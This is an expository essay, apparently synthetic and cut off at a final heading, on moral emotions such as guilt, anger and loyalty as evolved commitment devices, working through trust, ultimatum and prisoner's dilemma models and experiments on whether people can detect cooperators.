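# Moral emotions and rule-bound moral intuitions as evolved commitment devices

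## The commitment problem and the proposal that emotions solve it

Moral emotions are feelings, such as guilt, gratitude, outrage and loyalty, that people have about their own conduct and that of others. One account of their origin treats them as commitment devices, which make a person's later conduct predictable by removing or outweighing the temptation to do otherwise. A contract with a penalty clause is a familiar example. On this account, a feeling can have much the same effect without a court to enforce it. Someone who would feel wretched after cheating is unlikely to cheat. Other people can often tell this, and they offer that person better terms than they would offer someone known to act only on calculated self-interest. Some writers extend the account to the conviction that certain acts are forbidden whatever they would achieve.

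People often keep promises that have become burdensome, even when the other person could do nothing about a breach, and they pursue those who wronged them even when revenge will recover nothing. The economist Robert Frank, whose *Passions Within Reason* (1988) is the fullest early statement of the account, collected such cases: donors who give bone marrow to strangers, diners who tip well in restaurants they will never visit again, and people who go to great trouble to see justice done although it will not undo the injury. Such conduct can be fatal. A 1989 review of the book in The New York Review of Books mentions three CBS technicians who were killed in a Manhattan parking lot in 1982 by a gunman from whom they were trying to rescue a woman.

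People's desires can explain this behaviour, since a person who enjoys revenge gets something for the money. The puzzle is why so many people have feelings that steer them towards lower material payoffs, meaning what a choice yields in money, resources or offspring, leaving out how the chooser feels about it. Natural selection should have favoured people whose feelings steered them towards higher ones.

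### Two games, worked from the end

Theorists usually pose the problem of cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives the reward *R*, and if both defect, each receives *P*. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff *T* and the cooperator receives *S*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*. Both therefore defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation because *R* > *P*.

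Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that research on the evolution of cooperation has relied too heavily on this game. In much of human life, one person acts first and has to guess what the other will do afterwards, and they think games with that structure fit human morality better. Such games can be solved by backward induction, which means working out what the person making the last decision would do, then moving to the decision before it and assuming that whoever makes that one foresees what follows.

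Their simplified trust game has two players, a trustor and a trustee. The trustor has 3 euros and may keep them or send them all. If she sends them, the amount doubles, and the trustee can return 0, 2, 4 or 6 of the resulting 6 euros. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, because the game ends with his choice. The trustor foresees this and keeps her 3 euros, so the trustee ends with 0. If the trustee is instead bound to return 4, and the trustor knows it, she sends the money and finishes with 4 instead of 3, while he finishes with 2 instead of 0. Only a return of 4 leaves both better off than if she had kept her money, because a return of 0 or 2 would leave her with less than she started with, and a return of 6 would leave him with nothing.

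In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, here 4 euros, split in whole euros, and a responder accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount and is indifferent to an offer of 0, so the proposer offers 0 or 1. If the responder is instead bound to reject anything below 2, and the proposer knows this, he offers 2, because offering less would leave him with nothing.

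This reasoning doesn't single out the equal split. A responder known to reject anything below 3 would receive 3. In the simplest evolutionary version that Akdeniz and van Veelen describe, proposers know exactly what each responder will accept and care only about their own payoffs, so selection pushes responders' demands ever higher. The reasoning can explain why people reject low offers, but not, without some further assumption, why they so often set their minimum near one half.

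People in laboratory experiments do not behave like players who care only about money. Trustees return money in the trust game, and responders reject offers in the ultimatum game. Akdeniz and van Veelen also report an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson that combines the two games. One player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100. The second player then proposed how to divide the money, and the first could accept or reject the proposal. When first players could threaten to reject low offers, more of them invested, and their threats brought higher offers. Promises by the second player led even more first players to invest, and the second players kept their word.

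These results show that people act on a commitment even when doing so leaves them worse off. They are weaker evidence on whether being committed benefits people overall. In most laboratory games the players learn nothing about one another beforehand, so, as Akdeniz and van Veelen point out, the games can show only the disadvantage of being committed.

### Before the fact and after the fact

Both games contain a commitment problem, a situation in which a person gains if others believe a promise or threat but would also gain by not carrying it out when the time comes. The account depends on distinguishing two standpoints, which economists call *ex post* and *ex ante*. Ex post, when the other player has already moved, the trustee who returns 4 euros loses 4 euros he could have kept, and the responder who rejects an offer of 1 loses 1. Ex ante, when dispositions are formed and others respond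 to them, being known to be bound to these acts raises the actor's payoff. The trustee known to be bound is 2 euros better off than the known cheat, and the responder known to be bound gets 2 instead of 1 or nothing.

Being committed to returning the money benefits a trustee only if others know he is committed. If nobody can tell him from a cheat, he is trusted no more than a cheat is, and he loses 4 euros whenever somebody does trust him. The best position is to look bound without being bound, so impostors are a constant problem for commitments of this kind.

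Jason Collins's *Emotions*, a teaching text on behavioural economics, uses the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service to show how a feeling can make a threat credible. The company earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good. Once the service has been bad, the customer gets −1 if she complains and 1 if she stays silent, so she will stay silent. The company foresees this and ignores the threat. If anger would give her satisfaction worth 3 from complaining, she would get 2 from complaining and 1 from silence, so the company believes the threat and provides good service. Her material payoff from complaining is still −1. Anger changes only how she ranks her options at the last step, and the company, reasoning by backward induction, takes that ranking into account at the first. A commitment enforced by a person's own feelings or convictions, rather than by contracts or outside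 penalties, is a subjective commitment.

According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat is costly to its maker if it fails, and a promise is costly if it succeeds. A responder known to reject low offers may never have to reject one, while a trustee pays every time somebody trusts him. Promises and threats also differ in how they affect other people. The trustee's commitment turns 3 euros into 6 and both players share the gain, while the responder's only moves a fixed 4 euros in her direction. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the more extreme example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that will not pay for protection. He too is committed to rejecting low offers, and he makes everyone but himself poorer. The account therefore predicts vengefulness and extortion as readily as honesty, and it is not an argument that the moral emotions are good.

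The distinction bears on a claim, found mainly in writing on artificial intelligence, that strong outcome optimization must erode procedural norms such as keeping promises and not deceiving. Outcome optimization means choosing actions, or selecting the agents who choose them, by how well the resulting state of the world scores. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring. If it produced people who keep these norms even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, because a reputation for keeping them is beneficial, then the erosion is not inevitable, and the conditions under which it happens need study.

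### From Schelling to Frank

The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he found the strategic half of the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) states the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and cannot get the third party to cancel it, he has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

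Most of the essay concerns bargaining over a fixed gain, but Schelling saw that promises have the same structure. The legal "right" to be sued allows corporations to borrow, since nobody lends to a party that cannot be held to the debt. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the two may find no way to make that promise believable. Schelling suggested that the prisoner commit some disgraceful act in front of his captor, who could then blackmail him. One of the games at the end of the essay has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and his remedy is again an enforceable promise.

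Schelling's essay mentions emotion almost as an aside. He wrote that someone who threatens an act that would hurt himself might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage, though this is probably easiest for "the truly revengeful". Everyone else has to find another way to commit. When the essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the opening chapter generalised the idea, arguing that being manifestly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict and that it can be rational to wish oneself less so. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) credit Schelling with accidentally inventing a theory of the emotions. That seems right about the structure of his argument but generous about its content, since he described tactics, some deliberate and some instinctive, and did not explain why humans came to have a capacity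 for real revenge. He did remark that it was odd that no simple, universal way of making commitments exists, and later writers proposed to fill this gap.

In 1971 Robert Trivers, working separately in biology, gave an evolutionary account of the same feelings. He explained how natural selection could favour helping an unrelated individual who is likely to return the help, and he argued that several human feelings evolved to regulate such exchanges. Moralistic aggression, the anger people direct at those who take without giving, keeps partners from cheating. Guilt moves a cheat to make amends before the relationship breaks down. Trivers did not need commitment in Schelling's sense, because later favours make up for the helper's sacrifice.

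Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, joined the two lines in 1987 in a paper whose title is also its thesis, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Akdeniz and van Veelen credit him with adding that what a person wants can depend on what the other party has just done. This refinement matters for the evidence because a fixed taste for equality, or a fixed amount of kindness, would make a responder treat the same division of money alike however it came about. Anger and gratitude instead depend on the first mover's choice, as they should if their function is to influence that choice.

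Robert Frank asked which preferences would survive if material payoffs determined their selection. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts with blushing. A blush can expose a lie, but being a known blusher is a great advantage in deals that require trust. His model yields tastes that bind people to actions that will later seem unattractive, quite unlike the tastes economists normally assume. His 1988 book extended the argument to anger, love, sympathy and the sense of fairness. It also claimed that people do not adopt these feelings for their advantages and could not easily fake them, which makes the theory one of evolution rather than tactics. The proposal still generates new work. For example, *Credible Threats* (2025) builds a model in which anger gives spoken threats their force.

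The New York Review of Books criticized Frank for shifting between arguing that economists exaggerate material benefit as a motive and arguing that unselfish people obtain material benefit indirectly. He also uses "rational" inconsistently, sometimes to mean calculating egoism and sometimes to include the good sense of having uncalculating responses. This is a fair criticism of the writing, but I think most readers would agree that the argument holds once motive is separated from cause. A person who keeps a promise need not have any payoff in mind, even if payoffs explain why such people are common.

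### Repeated dealings and readable dispositions

Rigid conduct can benefit a person in two ways, and the writers above do not all rely on the same one. Trivers relied on repeated dealings. Schelling also described how these work, noting that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future agreements worth more than the immediate gain. For example, two parties who each pledge a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other gives too, can make the pledge safe by paying in small alternating instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. Where this works, keeping the agreement is still the better choice when the time comes to act, so a patient egoist would keep it even if he felt no guilt about cheating.

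Emotions may still help on this route, because people are impatient. Frank argued that people give too much weight to immediate rewards, and that guilt offsets the pull of an immediate gain because it also hurts immediately. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains this part of the theory and considers the objection that evolution could more simply have made people far-sighted. Collins replies that selection works on what already exists, and that strong impatience may have been useful for other purposes.

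Frank's more distinctive mechanism depends on readability, meaning how well others can tell a person's disposition before they deal with that person. A readable disposition can benefit its holder even when strangers meet only once. A trustor who can see that the trustee is bound to return money sends the 3 euros. The trustee then hands over 4 euros, although no one can reward or punish him at that point, and ends with 2 instead of nothing. Readability may change how a given partner behaves, or it may decide who gets a partner, since a trustor facing two trustees will pick the one who returns money. This second effect, partner choice, favours people who keep promises but works against those who make threats, because proposers who are free to choose prefer responders who seldom reject offers.

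Reputation makes the two routes hard to tell apart. People may keep promises to protect their reputation, in which case they can be trusted only while they expect further business. Or a record of kept promises may be evidence of character, in which case it also helps a stranger predict how someone will behave in a last dealing. Akdeniz and van Veelen favour the second reading and treat reputation as a channel for the information that commitment requires. Collins is less sure, noting that some psychopaths appear trustworthy and that if what stops cheats is eventually being found out, then reputation prevents most cheating and the hard-to-fake signal rather little. The two readings predict the same conduct in most of ordinary life, but they differ when a dealing is known to be the last or nobody will ever hear of it. Someone who is only protecting a reputation would then be expected to cheat,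 while someone bound by guilt would still be expected to keep the promise.

Akdeniz and van Veelen postpone the doubt about fakes. They propose to look first at how people behave and to infer from that behaviour that some way of committing must have evolved. The inference is only as strong as the case against other explanations of the behaviour, such as kinship or habits formed in repeated dealings. They argue more convincingly that detection need not be perfect, since a disposition can spread if it sometimes wins better treatment. How often it must do so depends on how much people lose when their trust is broken and on how common cheats are. Frank built a model of a mixed population to work that out.

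## When a disposition to keep faith does better than cheating

In the simplified trust game, a faithful trustee returns 4 of the 6 euros and keeps 2, while a cheat keeps all 6. A trustee whom nobody trusts gets nothing. A faithful trustee can therefore earn more than a cheat only if trustors trust faithful people more often. Suppose trustors send their money to a faithful trustee in a fraction *f* of encounters and to a cheat in a fraction *q*. The faithful trustee averages 2*f* euros per encounter and the cheat 6*q*. The faithful trustee does better when 2*f* > 6*q*, which means *q* must be less than a third of *f*. If trustors trust faithful people nine times in ten, for example, faithful trustees do better only if cheats are trusted fewer than three times in ten.

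More generally, if faithfulness earns *a* each time and cheating earns *b*, faithfulness pays when the ratio of the trust rates, *q*/*f*, is below the ratio of the payoffs, *a*/*b*. This condition is an illustration that uses Akdeniz and van Veelen's numbers; it does not come from a published model. The condition is harder to meet if trustees could earn money elsewhere. A trustee who could earn 1 euro elsewhere gains only 1 from a faithful dealing and 5 from cheating, so the threshold falls to one fifth. The condition is easier to meet if faithful trustees can keep more. A trustee who returned 3.10 would keep 2.90, and the threshold would rise to nearly one half.

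The trust rates result from trustors' self-interested decisions. A trustor who sends her 3 euros gets 4 back from a faithful trustee and nothing from a cheat, so she gains on average only if the chance that the trustee is faithful exceeds three quarters. Suppose 60 percent of trustees are faithful, and 90 percent of faithful trustees but only 20 percent of cheats show some sign, such as an open manner. Someone who shows the sign then has about an 87 percent chance of being faithful, and someone who lacks it about a 16 percent chance, so trustors trust only people who show it. Faithful trustees average 1.8 euros and cheats 1.2, so faithful trustees become more common.

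Faithful trustees do not take over the whole population. Once they make up more than 96 percent of it, even a trustee without the sign is more than 75 percent likely to be faithful, so trustors do best to trust everybody. Cheats then earn 6 while faithful trustees earn 2, and cheats multiply. When fewer than 40 percent of trustees are faithful, even a trustee with the sign is less than 75 percent likely to be faithful. Trustors then trust nobody, both kinds of trustee earn nothing, and selection between them stops. The example therefore shows that a faithful disposition does well once it is fairly common, but not how it became common.

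### Frank's mixed population

Frank's model also ends in a mixture of cooperators, who always cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and defectors, who never do. It gets there differently, because people must give up part of their payoff to find out which type they are dealing with. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earns 6 and the cooperator 0.

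If nobody can tell cooperators from defectors, people pair up at random. With a share *h* of cooperators in the population, a cooperator earns 4*h* on average and a defector earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 2 + 4*h*. The defector earns 2 more whatever the value of *h*, so cooperators die out. If everybody can tell the types apart at a glance, cooperators deal only with one another and earn 4. Defectors are left with each other and earn 2, so they die out.

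But defectors also gain by showing a sign that attracts cooperators. Selection therefore favours defectors who look more like cooperators, which produces mimics, people who show the signs of a commitment without being bound by it. Mimics make the signs harder to read, but not necessarily useless. In the model, cooperators can still recognise each other through careful scrutiny, which lowers the payoff of whoever does it by 1.

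A cooperator who scrutinizes potential partners finds another cooperator and nets 3. One who doesn't earns 4*h* on average, where *h* is the share of cooperators in the population. Scrutiny is worthwhile when 3 > 4*h*, that is, when *h* is below three quarters.

| Share of cooperators | Do cooperators scrutinise? | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
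| 80% | No | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 95% | No | 3.8 | 5.8 |

When cooperators make up less than three quarters of the population, they do better than defectors and their share grows. Above three quarters, they stop checking other people's types, so defectors can easily exploit them and their share shrinks. *Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of the teaching manual to Frank's economics textbook, uses the same model with payoffs of 6, 4, 8 and 0. Cooperators can buy goggles, at a cost of 1, that reveal a person's type. They net 5 with goggles and 6*h* without them, where *h* is the cooperators' share of the population, so that share settles at five sixths.

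In both cases, the share of cooperators settles at 1 minus the cost of scrutiny divided by the reward for mutual cooperation. Lowering the cost of scrutiny raises this share, but some defectors remain as long as the cost is above zero. The temptation payoff, which was central to the trust-rate condition, does not appear in this formula because scrutiny in the model never fails. While cooperators are checking, no defector can collect the temptation payoff of 6. If scrutiny could fail, the size of that payoff would matter again.

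When three-quarters of the population are cooperators, cooperators earn 3 whether or not they scrutinise. Defectors earn 2 while cooperators are scrutinising and 5 while they are not. If all cooperators scrutinise in some periods and none in others, defectors also average 3 when cooperators scrutinise in two periods out of three. Both scrutiny and cheating therefore persist. Collins explains the intuition in his summary of Frank's book. Monitoring for cheats is pointless if everyone is honest, so cheats can then thrive. But if almost everyone cheats, the few honest people will go to great lengths to find one another because they gain from it.

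The mixture also depends on scrutiny being worthwhile. The teaching manual includes a variant in which two defectors earn 5.5 each instead of 4. Cooperators with goggles still net only 5, so they do worse than defectors whatever their share of the population, and eventually disappear. A conscience that others can read brings its owner little when people who distrust each other can do nearly as well together as people who trust each other.

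### When selection acts on preferences

In Frank's model, cooperators always cooperate and defectors always defect. Economists have since studied a more flexible version, in which selection acts on preferences and people choose whatever they prefer in the circumstances. Their choices determine their material payoffs, which in turn determine which preferences spread.

Suppose a trustee in the trust game would pay *g* euros to avoid the guilt of keeping all the money. Keeping all 6 euros is worth 6 − *g* to him and returning 4 is worth 2, so he returns the 4 euros if *g* is greater than 4. Selection favours strong guilt if trustors can see *g*, because trustees with strong guilt then earn 2 and the others earn nothing. If trustors cannot see *g*, strong guilt only costs the trustee money, so selection favours weak guilt.

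Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this approach in 1992, in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games*. If players know one another's preferences, as Güth and Yaari assumed, a willingness to reciprocate at a material loss can survive, because other players take it into account before they act. The philosopher David Gauthier assumed only that people can partly read one another's dispositions when he argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements.

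Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel reached a much more general result in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). In almost every game, a player benefits from some departure from caring only about material payoffs, provided that others can observe it. The reason is easiest to see when players choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to work or how much to demand. Near a player's best choice, a small deviation barely lowers their payoff, but if the other player expects it and adjusts, the resulting gain can be much larger than that loss. The result still holds in some cases where others observe preferences imperfectly. Whether the useful departure is towards kindness or aggression depends on the game.

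*Evolution of Preferences*, by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, also published in 2007, compares different degrees to which people can see each other's preferences. It allows any preference to arise and pairs people at random. When people always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give everyone more if they all adopted it. Universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not efficient. When people never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could earn more by changing only their own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is universal defection. So if preferences are hidden and people meet at random, selection leads back to the behaviour of someone who cares only about material payoffs.

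Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that their conclusions for these extremes mostly hold when preferences are almost perfectly readable or almost unreadable. The one exception is that even a very small chance of seeing another person's preferences can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable. A little readability may therefore be enough to disturb a population of defectors, although it is not enough to keep a population of cooperators stable.

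In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed that unselfish preferences can survive even when nobody can observe them, but only if people meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance. The preference that survives is a weighted average of the person's own payoff, given what the partner actually does, and the payoff she would get if the partner did the same as she does. The weight on the second payoff is *κ*.

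With the payoffs used above, defecting against a cooperator is worth 6(1 − *κ*) + 2*κ*, or 6 − 4*κ*, while cooperating is worth 4, so the person cooperates if *κ* is greater than one half. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4*κ* and defecting is worth 2, so the threshold is the same. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours a weight *κ* equal to the degree of assortment. They measure assortment as the chance that a person with a rare preference meets someone who shares it, minus the chance that anyone else meets such a person. If people meet at random, assortment is zero and only selfish preferences are stable.

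This result explains how unselfish preferences could survive even if others can't detect them, but the mechanism is not commitment. People with these preferences do well because of whom they tend to meet, who may be relatives or people who grew up in the same place, and not because anyone treats them better for their disposition. Evidence that hidden preferences for fair dealing exist would therefore support Frank's account only if it also showed that the preferences changed how others behaved.

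### The secret handshake and its mimics

In 1990 Arthur Robson described how cooperation could start among defectors. In a population where everyone defects and earns 2, a mutant type appears with a new visible mark. It cooperates with anyone who has the mark and defects against everyone else. The mutants earn 2 against ordinary defectors, as the defectors do, and 4 against one another, so they spread. Robson called the mark a secret handshake. The mark avoids the problem of rarity that arose in the trust game, because the mutants lose nothing when they meet defectors.

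Cooperation starts to break down when a further mutant has the mark but defects against everybody. This mimic earns 6 from each handshaker it meets, and the handshaker gets 0. Mimics replace the handshakers until everyone has the mark, so it no longer distinguishes anybody. Each member of the population then earns 2 again, at least until another mark appears.

Mimicry does not cause this damage in every game. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each prefers a share of the stag to the hare he could catch alone. A hunter who expects his partner to hunt the stag has no reason to fake cooperation, because joining in is his best reply. A secret handshake can move a population of such hunters permanently to the better outcome, hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, however, a player gains by cheating a cooperative partner.

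A similar idea in biology is the green-beard effect, named after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. Critics of Frank's formal model say it assumes away the equivalent of a cheat with a green beard, because it ties each disposition to its own visible sign. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that such cheats are a real danger. They write that once a committed type has established itself, a mutant that only seems committed would have an advantage if there is noise or if people differ from one another.

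The blusher in Frank's 1987 paper suggests why guilt is hard to mimic. If the same emotion causes both the blush and the reluctance to cheat, a mutation that removes the emotion will remove the blush too. A successful mimic would need a separate mechanism that produced the outward signs of guilt without the guilt. Such a mechanism is harder to evolve than a fake beard, since a beard has nothing to do with how its owner behaves. Mimicry is still possible, and experiments are needed to show how difficult it is in practice.

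Readers and mimics may also evolve in response to one another. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes this as an arms race that could, but need not, end in a standoff. Frank argued that cooperators will invest more in scrutiny the more they lose by meeting cheats. By parallel reasoning, defectors will invest more in deception the more they gain from cheating. How much each side stands to gain depends on its alternatives. With the payoffs used above, a cooperator gains 4 by spotting a defector and finding a cooperator instead, and a defector also gains 4 by pairing with a cooperator instead of another defector. But if the cooperator's only alternative is to go without a partner, and that is worth 2, she gains only 2 by walking away from a cheat, while the defector still gains 4 by fooling her.

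People who cannot read each other well enough can fall back on explicit agreements. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, simulated a population in which some players try to predict what a partner will do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They act on the prediction if they are confident enough. Otherwise they pay to arrange an agreement under which anyone who breaks it owes compensation. These players face fake committers, who accept the agreement and defect anyway, and free-riders, who cooperate under an agreement but never pay to set one up.

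Players who combined prediction with agreements dominated the population when their predictions were accurate enough. When accuracy was too low relative to their confidence, free-riders took over. Players also did badly if they acted on predictions they had little confidence in. The ability to read others helped most where arranging agreements greatly reduced players' payoffs or compensation was too low to deter cheating, and a trustworthy character would be most useful in these same conditions. In the simulation, though, the accuracy of prediction is set in advance, and deceivers can't evolve better disguises.

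### Can people tell who will cooperate?

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested his assumption that people can read one another's dispositions, in an experiment reported in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. Strangers talked in groups of three, some for as long as half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Some groups were free to exchange promises. After separating, each participant chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted both of their choices.

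Participants cooperated in 146 of the 198 choices, or 74 percent. They predicted cooperation 161 times and were right in 130 cases, or 81 percent. They predicted defection 37 times and were right in 21 cases, or 57 percent, although only 26 percent of all choices were defections, so they could tell something about one another. The trust-rate condition, however, depends on how often cooperators and defectors were each trusted. Participants expected cooperation from 89 percent of those who cooperated and from 60 percent of those who defected.

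Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, questioned whether success of this kind supports the evolutionary argument. Their players also predicted each other's choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partner to, so selection would favour the selfish players. Comparing earnings tests the theory more directly than measuring accuracy, because the theory requires cooperators to earn more than selfish players, and they may not do so even when people predict far better than chance. Frank (2005) replied in the same issue with *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*. He restated his rule that economists may add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't hamper people in acquiring resources under competition. Honest players' earnings are therefore the relevant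 measure under his rule too.

How well people can predict who will defect probably depends on what they talk about beforehand. Joseph Manson and colleagues had unacquainted students of the same sex talk in groups of three, without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013) reported that the students could not predict one another's choices better than chance. Only people who watched the conversations on video, also without knowing about the game, came close to doing so, and their predictions were reliably accurate only for people of the opposite sex. The study also examined four gestures that DeSteno and colleagues, including Frank, had proposed a year earlier as signs of untrustworthiness: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching the hands. None of them predicted who would defect.

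Adam Sparks and colleagues returned to games that players knew about in advance. Their 2016 paper, *We Can See Inside*, reported accurate predictions after a face-to-face meeting. Two explanations fit the contrast with Manson's result. People who know that a game is coming may be planning to cheat, and the plan may show. Or they may discuss the game and make promises, which honest people then keep. In that case, observers learn from what people say about the game and need not be judging character.

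The wider literature is mixed. *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (Schniter and Shields, 2024) lists three earlier studies that support accurate prediction and twelve, including Manson's and Sparks's, that give it partial support or none. One of the twelve found that people predicted better than chance from clips of one to five seconds but not from clips of one to two minutes, which is hard to explain if longer exposure reveals more of a person's character. In another, Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) paid students for accurate judgments of photographed faces, but the judgments were unrelated to how trustworthy the people in the photographs had been.

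Schniter and Shields separated sources of information that earlier experiments had combined. They filmed 94 students at a Californian university just before the students chose to "Split" or "Take All" in a prisoner's dilemma. If both split, each received 5 dollars. If only one took all, that player received 10 dollars and the other nothing, and if both took all, neither received anything. They then paid 422 people from around the world to guess each student's choice. Some raters saw a silent video of two or three seconds, some a still photograph, some only a label giving the student's gender, and some only an identification number.

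In the first round, 74.5 percent of the students split. Raters correctly identified 59.8 percent of the cooperators and 44.8 percent of the cheats. They were right about 56 percent of the time overall, but would have been right 74.5 percent of the time if they had guessed "Split" for every student. Their accuracy was better than chance in three of the four conditions, but photographs and videos did not make them more accurate than the gender label did. Raters expected women to be more cooperative, and in this sample 86 percent of the women and 61 percent of the men split. Raters seem to have relied mostly on gender when judging faces, which cannot help them tell which men are honest.

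The study is a limited test of Frank's theory. The students knew they would play the same partner at least twice, so a selfish student had a reason to split in the first round. Viewers who failed to predict first-round choices might therefore still be able to recognise a person who would be faithful when cheating carried no risk. The videos also had no sound, and nobody in them was trying to win anyone's trust.

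About three quarters of players cooperated in both experiments, the same share as in Frank's model with a scrutiny cost of 1. This match doesn't support Frank, because the model's result depends on the payoffs and cost chosen for the example, and other numbers would give a different share.

### Is the accuracy enough?

In the trust game, keeping faith does better than cheating only if trustors trust cheats less than a third as often as they trust faithful people. If people trust those they expect to cooperate, the ratio in Schniter and Shields's experiment is 55.2 to 59.8, or 0.92. In their own game, a successful cheat earns twice what a cooperator earns, so the ratio would have to fall below one half. With accuracy this low, keeping faith could do better only where a successful cheat earned less than about 8 percent more than a cooperator.

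The ratio in the 1993 experiment is 0.67, which is low enough for keeping faith to do better when cheating brings less than about one and a half times what honesty brings. That is true of many small temptations but not of the trust game, where cheating brings three times as much. Partner choice lowers the ratio. If a trustor has to choose between one faithful person and one cheat, picks the one she expects to cooperate, and tosses a coin when she expects the same of both, she will pick the faithful person about 65 percent of the time. The ratio is then about 0.55, which is still too high for the trust game.

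Trust rates also depend on how strict people are, and the 1993 participants were lenient: they expected cooperation four times out of five. Suppose the signs they relied on vary in strength and are normally distributed, with the same spread among cooperators and cheats but a higher average among cooperators. Their predictions then imply that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Stricter observers who read the signs equally well but trusted only about half of all faithful people would trust about one cheat in six. They would therefore trust cheats about a third as often as faithful people, which is the ratio the trust game requires.

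Trustors would have reason to be this strict if about a third of trustees were cheats. If cheats became more common, trustors would become stricter and faithful trustees would gain ground, while if cheats became rarer, trustors would relax and cheats would gain. The population would settle at roughly two thirds faithful. This illustration assumes that trustors know how common cheats are and respond sensibly, but it shows that a fairly inaccurate reading of trustees could sustain a large faithful population even when the temptation to cheat is strong.

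The answer then depends on whether the accuracy found in 1993 is typical. If Schniter and Shields's figures are closer to the truth, the averages are only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and trustors would have to reject almost everyone before the ratio fell to one third. The current evidence counts against the idea that a glance at a stranger's face reveals enough for honesty to do better than cheating. It gives more support to the idea that talking about the dealing in question reveals enough, though that support comes from few experiments, and promises may account for much of the effect.

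People outside the laboratory rarely have to judge others at a glance. They can ask what someone thinks of an act of cheating, or whether there are things that person would never do, and they can find out how the person behaved last time. In Schniter and Shields's second round, raters learned what each student and his or her partner had done in the first. The raters' guesses became more accurate in all four conditions, and seeing a photograph or video now helped as well. They learned more from a single past choice than they had from a face. If faithful dispositions did spread because others could recognise them, people probably recognised them more from observed conduct than from involuntary signs such as the blush.

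## Guilt and loyalty: staying faithful when cheating or leaving pays

People can predict a person's behavior from her past conduct only if something makes her act consistently, even when she could gain by cheating. Guilt could make people keep their promises, and loyalty could keep them in friendships, marriages and groups that they might otherwise leave whenever something better came along.

### The two jobs of guilt

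O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, cites evidence that the prospect of guilt keeps people from breaking norms, and that people who feel guilty after breaking them apologise, give gifts, accept punishment and sometimes punish themselves.

Only anticipated guilt, which deters cheating, is a commitment in the strict sense, because it can persuade a trustor in the trust game to send her money. Guilt that begins after the trustee has kept everything comes too late to influence her decision. It may still benefit him, because an apology can save a relationship worth more to him than what he gives up by apologising, but a purely selfish, patient person would apologise for the same reason.

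Repair can become part of a commitment if others foresee it. Suppose a trustee who keeps all 6 euros will later feel driven to pay back 4 and add a gift worth 1. Cheating then leaves him with 1 euro instead of the 2 he would have had by keeping faith. A trustor who knows this about him can trust him.

Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au reported two experiments on guilt in 2003. In one, inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players cooperate more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) cite this result in support of their own model in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*. In the other experiment, people who felt guilty after making a selfish offer in an ultimatum game tended to be more generous when they played again a week later. *Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* describes a repeated game about sharing household electricity,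 in which anger led players to retaliate and defect more, while guilt restored cooperation. All these games continued after the breach, so players could also have profited from restoring cooperation. The results show that guilt leads people to make amends, but not that it makes them keep a promise when they have nothing further to gain.

### Guilt about letting someone down

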